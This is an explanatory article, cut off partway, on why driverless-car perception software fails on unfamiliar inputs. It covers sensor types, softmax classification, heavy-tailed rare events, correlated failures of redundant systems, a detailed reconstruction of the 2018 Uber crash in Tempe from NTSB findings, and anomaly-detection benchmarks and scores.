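# Why driverless cars fail on unfamiliar sensor inputs, and why redundant systems can fail with them

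## How a driverless car perceives, and what an unfamiliar input is

A driverless car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Its automated driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that do the driving. Driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars use much of the same equipment, but a human remains responsible for watching the road. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. Those of Waymo, a sister company of Google, have covered more than 200 million miles, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

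The software in these cars learns from examples. Engineers record many road scenes, label what is in them, and adjust a neural network (a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values) until its outputs match the labels. The network then works well on scenes that resemble the recordings, which make up nearly all of a normal trip. For the rest, engineers provide backups: extra sensors, separate software that checks the main software, and people who can help remotely. A backup helps only if it still works on the inputs that make the main component fail.

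### From sensor to brake

Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, divide the work of an automated driving system into sensing, perception and control. Suppose that a pedestrian steps off the kerb 28 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. The sensors record raw signals. Detection finds the part of those signals that belongs to an object and estimates where the object is. Classification assigns the object a class from a fixed list, such as vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. Tracking links the detection to earlier detections of the same object and estimates its speed. If the object has moved 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second, its speed is 1.5 metres a second. Prediction extends the track into the next few seconds, and it uses the class because pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars move differently. Planning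 selects a path and a speed that stay clear of the predicted positions, and control turns the plan into steering and braking commands.

The car has little time to complete these steps. If the pedestrian starts three metres from the car's path, she reaches it in two seconds. At about 14 metres a second, the car covers the 28 metres to the same point in that time. Firm braking takes up roughly 14 of those metres, which leaves about one second for every step before the brakes. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said of a similar case, in which an object appears from behind a parked car, that "milliseconds really matter."

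An error at one stage affects the stages after it. The planner works from the list of objects that perception produces, so a pedestrian missing from the list has no effect on the plan. Engineers call this failure to detect an object a miss. A false alarm, in which the car responds to a hazard that is not there, is also dangerous, because braking hard for nothing may cause a rear-end collision. Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

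In early systems, a separate program did each job. Waymo has since replaced many of these programs with a few large networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that combines signals from all the sensors to detect objects. A slower vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text, interprets the whole scene. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car. A separate validation layer then checks these paths. The jobs are no longer as clearly separated, but the car still has to do each one.

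### What each sensor type measures

A camera records colour, outline and texture, which makes it the best sensor for telling one kind of object from another, and the one that can distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. A single image doesn't directly measure distance or speed, so software has to infer both. Cameras are also unreliable on their own in extreme weather and where the light changes abruptly, as at the mouth of a tunnel, according to *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023).

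Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echo. The echo's delay gives the distance to an object, and its shift in frequency gives how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar works equally well in the dark and almost as well in bad weather. But conventional car radar has poor angular resolution, so it measures an object's direction only roughly and its shape hardly at all. Pandharipande and colleagues point out that in nuScenes, a large public collection of driving data, there can be fewer than ten radar points from one vehicle. So few points make it hard to tell a bridge or a sign above the road from an obstacle on it. Newer radars with many antennas produce much denser pictures but need more computing and power.

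Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Each return gives a point in three dimensions, and together the points trace the shapes around the car, day or night. Lidar measures distance more accurately than radar, but it does not detect colour, and most units do not measure speed directly. The points thin out with distance, so a pedestrian far enough away returns too few to be recognised. Falling snow also reflects the pulses, creating dense clouds of false points.

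No sensor type does everything well, so most developers of driverless cars combine several. The sixth-generation system that Waymo (2024) announced has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away. Waymo (2026) relies on lidar and radar when rain, grime or ice limits a camera.

Sensor fusion combines these signals into one picture of the surroundings, and it can happen before or after detection. In late fusion, each sensor type has its own detection software, and the system merges the detections. In early fusion, the system merges the nearly raw signals and runs one detector on the result. Early fusion lets weak evidence from several sensors add up, so a faint outline in the camera image and a few lidar points may together be enough for a detection. But because the car then has only one detector, the system can't check for mistakes by comparing its output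 with another detector's.

### Why a classifier gives an answer to everything

A classifier's set of classes is fixed when its training ends. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed-set assumption and gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs, which implicitly assumes that the world contains nothing else. Given a photograph of a horse, the network outputs "cat" or "dog". The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that traditional classification methods generally have to assign every input to one of the trained classes.

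The constraint comes from the last step of the calculation. The network computes a raw score for each class, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. Each class's share is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The example here uses invented scores from a four-class classifier for a bear standing in a residential street.

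| Class | Raw score | Exponential of the score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4 | 54.6 | 83% |
| Vehicle | 2 | 7.4 | 11% |
| Cyclist | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |
| Traffic cone | 0 | 1.0 | 2% |

The list has no entry for "bear" or "none of these", so the classifier labels the bear a pedestrian at 83 percent. That figure reflects how far the pedestrian score exceeds the other three. It does not measure whether any of the four classes fits. If every raw score were ten lower, as might happen with an object that matches no class, the formula would return the same shares.

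One simple safeguard is to raise a warning whenever the highest share is low, but the bear would trigger no warning at any threshold below 83 percent. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that softmax outputs are often confidently wrong on inputs unlike the training data. Other methods separately measure how unfamiliar an input is. The road benchmark *DriveOSS* (2026), for example, provides an outlier class in addition to its 19 ordinary ones.

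Misclassifying an object is not always harmful. A car that mistakes a bear for a pedestrian and brakes has behaved correctly. The greater danger is that a detector labels an unknown object "background", as many detectors can do for any region of an image. The object then never reaches the tracker or the planner.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

Machine learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike those the software was trained on. The term comes from statistics, in which the training examples are a sample from some distribution of possible scenes, and the new input does not appear to come from that distribution. According to Sinha and colleagues, the field has no generally agreed definition more precise than that. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) propose one for driving in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. They call such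 an input a corner case, and define it as a pair of scene and correct label whose probability is close to zero in the training data.

By this definition, whether an input is familiar depends on the training data, not on what a human driver finds strange. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an earlier catalogue lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell systems that drive the car only in traffic jams. Fog stops being a corner case once the training data contain enough of it. An unfamiliar input also doesn't have to be extreme. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a system trained on dry roads and wet roads that encounters a damp one. The damp road lies between two conditions that the training data cover well, and the software may arbitrarily treat it as either.

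Several research groups have sorted unfamiliar inputs into levels. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) is the most useful catalogue for a newcomer because it describes each level with ordinary scenes. Three kinds of unfamiliar input are enough for discussing backup systems.

A signal is degraded when the sensor records the scene poorly, even if the scene itself is normal. Breitenstein and colleagues list low sun blinding a camera when the car turns west, a leaf on the windscreen, and dead pixels after a camera has fallen. Fog and heavy snow also degrade the signal.

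An unknown object gives a clear signal that matches no class on the system's list. Examples include a bear, and a person on crutches or with a wheeled walking frame. The second example is more worrying because people with walking frames are common on streets but may be scarce in the training data.

The last kind is a semantic anomaly, a scene of individually familiar objects whose combination or setting changes what they mean. Koopman compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the post of a permanent sign, and the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go on. In the other, a construction worker holds the pole, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) lists people pictured on a billboard as an example.

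Semantic anomalies are hard to fit into definitions based on training data. Schmidt and colleagues reason that a known object in an odd place either looks unknown to the network, if the network has learned to rely on location, or causes no difficulty. This is a fair account of detection, but it omits the stop-sign case, where a detector can identify every object correctly and the car can still drive off at the wrong moment.

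### Why more training does not remove rare events

The natural response to each failure is to collect examples of it and retrain the system. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argued in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, that this may never be enough. The distribution of surprises may have a heavy tail, meaning that an enormous number of different surprises are each very rare but together fairly common.

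If there were 100,000 kinds of surprise and a car met each kind once every 10 million miles, it would meet a surprise every 100 miles on average. If engineers found and fixed 1,000 kinds, they would remove 1 percent of the surprises, and the average distance between surprises would rise from 100 miles to about 101.

Koopman compares two situations that both start with one unsafe surprise per million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing shows every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same billion miles shows about 1 percent of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises to only 1.01 million miles. Since the early failure rate is the same in both situations, a company would have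 to check whether the same failures kept recurring or new ones kept appearing to tell which it faced.

How heavy the tail is remains an empirical question, and Koopman's slide puts a question mark after the phrase. In 200 million miles, Waymo's cars would have met each kind of surprise about 20 times in the simple case, but only about 0.2 percent of the kinds in Koopman's second situation.

The number of ways familiar things can combine gives some reason to expect a heavy tail of rare situations. A hundred familiar things can form 4,950 different pairs and 161,700 different triples, and some of these call for special behaviour. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) adds that semantic anomalies are extremely rare by definition, which leaves few to learn from. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* argues that many driving situations permit several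 valid responses, so recorded behaviour is an inconsistent guide even where it exists. Mobileye sells self-driving technology, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

The arithmetic assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Training on one strange obstacle may well help with the next, and Koopman accepts in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of the argument, that generalising from road data will help. Waymo simulates rare scenes before its cars meet them on the road, but concedes that nobody can find every one. Its vision-language model also draws on knowledge from outside driving. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lanes beside it are clear, the model can contribute a signal to turn around or take another route. However, Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control, so they offer little help when a pedestrian steps off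 the kerb and the car has one second to start braking. Koopman also observes that retraining on a known problem sometimes does not fix it.

### The promise of redundancy

If training can never prepare a car for every unfamiliar input, the car needs a way to stay safe when it meets one. Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job, so that the car stays safe if one fails. It is appealing because, when two components fail independently, the chance that both fail together is the product of their separate chances. Two components that each fail once in 10,000 times would then fail together once in 100 million times. To reach that figure with one component, engineers would have to make it 10,000 times more reliable.

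The rule suits hardware that breaks at random, where a worn connector in one radar is no evidence that another has failed. Errors on unfamiliar inputs are different. Yatbaz and colleagues stress that perception can fail even when every part is working, because the training data contained nothing similar. Two identical computers running identical software would both misclassify the bear as a pedestrian. Designers therefore aim for diverse redundancy, in which the components are built differently and so are less likely to fail together.

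If the two components don't fail independently, the second number in the calculation must be how often the backup fails on inputs that the first component also fails on. Suppose the backup fails on one in 100 of those inputs. Both components then fail together once in a million times, which is a hundred times more often than the product of their overall failure rates. If the backup fails on half of those inputs, both fail together once in 20,000 times, so adding the backup has only halved the failure rate. Errors that coincide more often than they would by chance are called correlated errors. They can't be detected from the backup's overall failure rate, which is once in 10,000 in every version of this example.

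Sensors of different types can plausibly fail independently on some inputs. Low sun that blinds a camera has no effect on radar. Fog, however, degrades both cameras and lidar, and engineers call such a shared source of trouble a common cause. For a traffic light, there may be no redundancy between sensor types, because radar and lidar cannot detect the colour. With unknown objects and semantic anomalies, the sensors may all deliver good signals, and the outcome depends on whether the software that processes them has the same gaps. Separately developed software can still share gaps. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written programs failed together on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

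## Tempe, 2018: a woman pushing a bicycle is never classified as a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the northbound side of Mill Avenue, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it and take over in an emergency.

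The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists each label the software gave Herzberg and each path it predicted for her, so a reader can follow the failure from one stage of the system to the next. The investigators assumed that a system still in development would make mistakes, and they concentrated on why nothing else had made up for this one.

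### From first detection to impact

The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software combined their signals and labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The table summarizes the record of the last seconds before the crash. "Static" means that the software predicted the object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
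|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No |
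| 1.5 | Other | Static | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Fully |

When radar first detected Herzberg, the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 miles an hour, or roughly 20 metres a second. She was already in the road, about three metres from the kerb of the median, walking from the car's left to its right. Over the next four seconds, the software repeatedly changed how it classified her and never predicted that she would enter the car's path.

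At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The software now labelled her "other", predicted that she would stay still, and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three-tenths of a second later, there was no room to do this. The label had changed back to "bicycle", and the system registered an emergency for the first time. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. It had been slowing slightly, but only for a right turn on its route at the next junction.

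Radar and lidar had therefore detected Herzberg in good time, and the software kept her on its list of objects until the crash. The software failed in how it handled her classification and her position.

### How each new label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal that depended on its label. It assumed that a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Whenever the label changed, however, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new. That left only one known position, which is not enough to calculate a speed or direction.

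The label "other" made matters worse. The software assigned no goal to an object with this label, so it predicted that the object would stay still, and it did not treat the object as an obstacle unless it was already directly in the car's path. Uber's system had a category for unknown objects, which the four-class classifier in the bear example lacked, but its planner responded to them less cautiously than to known objects. Detecting unknown objects is a separate problem, and solving it would not have helped here without a better rule for responding to them.

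In the 1.7 seconds after the first detection, Herzberg walked about three metres and entered the lane next to the car's. Each lane was 4.1 metres wide. At that pace, she would be in the car's lane from about 2.3 to 4.7 seconds later, and the car was 3.9 seconds away. A rough calculation from her earlier positions would have shown a collision course almost four seconds ahead, but the software had discarded most of those positions.

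Keeping the earlier tracking history might not have been enough. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the "vehicle" label had lasted 0.3 seconds, in which Herzberg had moved about half a metre to the right. The software used this short history, but combined it with the goal it assumed for a vehicle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. A longer history would have helped only if the software had given it more weight than the label.

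Having several sensor types did not help either. Radar estimated Herzberg's speed when it first detected her, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no known speed. The radar estimate may have been poor anyway, because she was walking across the radar's line of sight. Signals from all the sensors passed through the same tracking and prediction rules, so a flaw in those rules affected them all.

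The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing if they were near a crosswalk, but assigned them no goal elsewhere. It could still use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

The system's crosswalk rule probably affected how it predicted pedestrians' paths, and the classifier failed to label Herzberg a pedestrian for some other reason. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB's final report can be read that way, because it attributes the missing label to the missing crosswalk. But the NTSB also describes how the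 software predicted paths for pedestrians away from crosswalks, which it could do only if it could recognise them there. A person behind a bicycle frame has features of both a pedestrian and a bicycle. Cameras are the sensors best suited to telling objects apart, but the forward camera's recording shows Herzberg only from about two seconds before impact, so they probably contributed little before then.

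The scene only partly fits the description of a semantic anomaly. A person, a bicycle and a road are all familiar, and their combination changed what the car should have expected. But Uber already knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and its training course used motorised dummies to rehearse the situation. Koopman's heavy-tail argument does not excuse a failure on something the company was already training its staff to handle. A person pushing a bicycle across at night is rarer, and the report does not analyse how many such people the training data included.

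No part of the car reported a fault. If a sensor failed or the data recorder stopped working, the system sounded an alert and handed control to the operator. Nothing triggered this fallback in the last seconds, because the radar and lidar were working, the software was following its rules, and the system did not treat a label that changed several times in three seconds as a sign of trouble. The crash is a clear example of the failure that Yatbaz and colleagues describe.

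### A second without braking

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, by design, did not brake for the next second. The effect of this delay depends on how much room the car needed to stop.

Uber limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, so the car could slow by at most 7 metres a second each second. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 44 miles an hour, or 19.7 metres a second, the car would need about 28 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.4 seconds without braking.

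Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the car takes 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking allowed, while it travels about 25 metres and slows by only 4.9 metres a second. Stopping from the remaining 14.8 metres a second takes another 16 metres, for a total of about 41 metres, or 2.1 seconds of travel at the original speed.

The system therefore had to recognise the collision course at least 2.1 seconds before impact to stop within its braking limits. It did so 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the point of collision. The car could brake harder than Uber allowed. Tempe police found that it could decelerate at an average of about 9 metres per second squared on that stretch of road.

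If avoiding a collision would require harder braking than the software was permitted to use, it classed the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. For one second it held back its braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but received no alert that it had begun. After that second, the car braked if permitted braking could now avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

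These rules left little chance of useful braking. A situation counted as an emergency only if the braking the system was allowed to use could not prevent the collision. A second later the car would be nearly 20 metres closer, so the same braking could work only if the hazard had moved or had been a false detection. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The data do not show whether the gentle slowing had begun by the time Vasquez turned the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

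Ending the suppression alone would not have prevented the collision. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment it detected the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 miles an hour, by the same arithmetic. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase still in force, the impact speed would have been more than 30. Todd Humphreys, quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, estimated that braking over the final 1.3 seconds could have cut the speed from 43 to 24 miles an hour and given her a better chance of surviving.

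According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the software would detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The investigators did not report how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking, so the figure does not show that false alarms caused them.

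The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining the delay with a design that would not brake for an unavoidable collision. Uber had reduced false alarms by accepting more misses, and relied on a human to catch them.

### The emergency brake that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with its own emergency braking system, City Safety. It used a radar and a camera to detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, warned the driver of a collision ahead, and braked if the driver did not respond. Uber had set up the car to switch City Safety off whenever the automated driving system was in control.

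News reports soon confused Volvo's braking system with Uber's. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber had disabled Volvo's system to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", but that was Uber's reason for limiting its own. The companies gave the NTSB two other reasons for switching off Volvo's. The Volvo and Uber radars worked on the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent braking commands.

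Both were engineering problems, and any car with two separate systems that can brake needs an answer to the second, but Uber solved them fairly quickly once it tried. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, the company had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on rules for which system had priority, and City Safety stayed on while Uber's system drove.

Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe. Its engineers created 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, with slightly different speeds and angles based on the video, and assumed that she walked in a straight line at a constant pace. In the simulation, the system detected her at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less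 than 10 miles an hour.

City Safety would thus have started to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome came from how each system then responded. City Safety would have braked hard at once, while Uber's software waited a second and then slowed the car gently.

In the simulation, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which is generous at night. City Safety's pedestrian function was rated only up to 43 miles an hour, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that until about a second before impact. Physical tests partly support the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 of the same year at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European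 crash-test programme, found that another Volvo model with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 miles an hour.

City Safety would have provided diverse redundancy because another company had built it, with its own sensors and software, and it did not share the rules that made Uber's system lose track of Herzberg. One crash cannot show how often the two systems would have failed together in other scenes, but the evidence suggests that the backup would probably have worked in this one. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that Volvo's system "was better able to detect a pedestrian" that night than the system that had replaced it.

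### The operator as the last backup

With Volvo's braking off and Uber's suppressed, braking depended on Vasquez. Uber required operators to watch the road and keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Phone records show that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. In-car video shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

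An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car towards the scene could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. Drivers on a bend usually watch the road ahead rather than its edges, so the NTSB assumed that even a careful driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. It estimated that such a driver would have had between two and four seconds to see her and start braking. The estimate is cautious because it allows two full seconds for braking, and a braking car covers about half the distance it would cover in the same time at a constant speed.

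If the software's failures had come at random moments, Vasquez would have been looking down during about a third of them. A backup that is absent a third of the time can at best prevent two thirds of the crashes. Her inattention differs from the correlated errors described earlier because nothing about Herzberg made Vasquez look away. She also looked down on ordinary stretches of road, including for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same section of Mill Avenue on the previous lap.

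However, the software's reliability did affect how well Vasquez watched it. People who monitor a machine that rarely fails become worse at noticing when it does, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Experiments have found this effect in industrial monitoring and air traffic control, and the agency had seen it in crashes of cars with driver assistance. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. If developers improve the software but leave the human's job unchanged, they can therefore expect the human to become a less reliable backup.

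Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. This removed a second person who might have noticed a hazard or objected to the phone. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, even though Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine, but it had never disciplined Vasquez.

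### Perception failure or bad design?

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, safety manager or formal safety plan. The agency also cited Arizona's lack of oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which methamphetamine may have influenced, but it did not list the misclassification as a cause.

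Some critics think this ordering blames the wrong party. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that the probable cause contradicts the NTSB's own analysis. If people are as bad at monitoring automation as the agency found, a company that relies on one person to do it should expect her to fail. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a survey of lessons from disasters, similarly treats the case as one in which responsibility moved to the human operator although the automated system had also failed. Criminal responsibility also fell on the operator. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, according to *What's my role?* (Ryan, 2024). Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

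The view of the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, was closer to the critics' than the formal finding suggests. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him as calling the software's and the operator's errors "symptoms of a deeper problem", by which he meant the safety culture. In *Learning from the failure of autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2021) used the investigation reports to sort the sources of risk into five groups, only one of which is technological. The others are structural, organisational, cultural and epistemic. The epistemic group concerns what people knew and could know about the system.

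The classification error contributed to the crash, but so did other failures. If the software had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian and kept that label, it could have predicted her crossing from her speed, even without a crosswalk. Even with the wrong labels, it could have predicted the collision if it had kept her earlier positions and given them proper weight. The collision course was visible almost four seconds before impact, and gentle braking required only 2.1 seconds. If both the labels and the prediction had been wrong but City Safety had been on, the car would probably have avoided her or hit her at low speed. Even with City Safety off, an attentive operator would probably have stopped.

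Any one of these changes would probably have saved her life, so the classification error was only one of several conditions for the crash, though it was the hardest to prevent. The NTSB describes identifying objects as a challenge for any automated driving system, and concludes that developers should expect errors and provide for them. Uber chose to discard the history, treat unknown objects as static, hold back the brakes, switch off City Safety and remove the second operator, and it could have made each of these decisions differently with the technology it had. The perception error started the sequence, but most of the reasons it ended in a death lay in design and organisation. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety, similarly describes the crash as a breakdown between perceiving and acting that weak oversight made worse.

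Uber made similar repairs. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had ended action suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The company also set up a separate safety department. In August 2020 it promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

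Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software, from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is limited evidence, because Uber ran the test itself on a scene its engineers had already studied closely. The new version also included so many changes that the test could not show which one improved the result. And because the software classified Herzberg correctly this time, the test did not show how it would respond to a person it failed to recognise.

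Uber told investigators that ending the suppression had not increased false alarms. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. At that speed, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 9 metres instead of 28, so the software has much more time to decide whether a hazard is real. Uber had not tested whether it could drop the delay at 45 miles an hour without more false alarms.

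## Tests of whether perception software can notice unknown objects

Uber's software had a label for unknown objects, but such a label helps only if the software can tell that an object is unknown. Since 2016, researchers have tested this ability on road scenes where they have marked the strange objects by hand. Most tests use segmentation, in which a network assigns each pixel of an image a class such as road, car or person. A detection method then gives each pixel an anomaly score, which should be high if the pixel belongs to something outside the network's classes.

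### What the test images contain

Debris on the road contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025). For *Lost and Found* (2016), the first dataset devoted to small road hazards, Peter Pinggera and colleagues placed objects on streets around Stuttgart and labelled more than 2,000 images from a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing the views from two lenses. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts 42 types of object in these images.

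*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) combines some of these images with a larger set of ordinary street scenes into which its developers digitally pasted objects. Pasting objects takes little effort, but a network may respond to mismatched lighting or edges rather than to the object itself.

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) created the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* benchmark to include more variety than Lost and Found, in which they count only nine types of object, apparently because they group them more broadly. Its anomaly track has 100 photographs from the web, each with at least one unknown object, such as an animal or an unusual vehicle. "Unknown" means outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the street-image collection that most of these networks train on. The obstacle track has 327 photographs of things like stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road, some of them at night or in snow. In this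 track, the software must find anything on the road that the car cannot drive over, whether or not it belongs to a known class. Chan and colleagues keep the correct labels private and score all entries themselves, which makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

STU extends the test to lidar. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 70 drives past strange objects. They staged 68 of those drives by putting things such as a chair or a computer monitor on quiet roads. A typical scan has about 100,000 points, and only a few dozen belong to the strange object.

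### How the scoring works

A method flags a pixel as anomalous when its anomaly score exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. The main measure, average precision, averages this share over all detection rates, where the detection rate is the share of anomalous pixels flagged. A perfect method gets 100 percent, and random scores get roughly the percentage of anomalous pixels in the data. A second measure, the false-positive rate at 95 percent detection, is the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the anomalous ones.

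Both measures count pixels, so one large animal close to the camera can outweigh many small objects far away. Chan and colleagues therefore also count whole regions. They count an object as found if the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area the two regions cover, exceeds a threshold. The best method in 2021 had an average precision of 85.5 percent on the anomaly track. At an overlap threshold of 50 percent, it found 147 of the 262 regions and raised 421 false alarms.

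### Four detection methods

The oldest method uses the probability of the top class. If p₁ to p_K are the shares that softmax gives the K classes, the anomaly score is

A = 1 − max(p₁, …, p_K).

For the bear labelled a pedestrian at 83 percent, the score is only 0.17. On the anomaly track in 2021, this method reached an average precision of 28 percent. When set to catch 95 percent of the anomalous pixels, it also wrongly flagged 72 percent of the normal ones.

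The energy score uses the raw scores f₁ to f_K before softmax turns them into shares:

E = −log(exp f₁ + … + exp f_K).

The exponentials of the bear's four raw scores add up to 65.7, so its energy is −4.2. If every raw score were ten lower, the softmax shares would be the same, but the energy would rise to 5.8. Energy therefore reflects how strongly the input matches any class at all, which softmax shares do not. This helps detect unknown objects only if they produce low raw scores.

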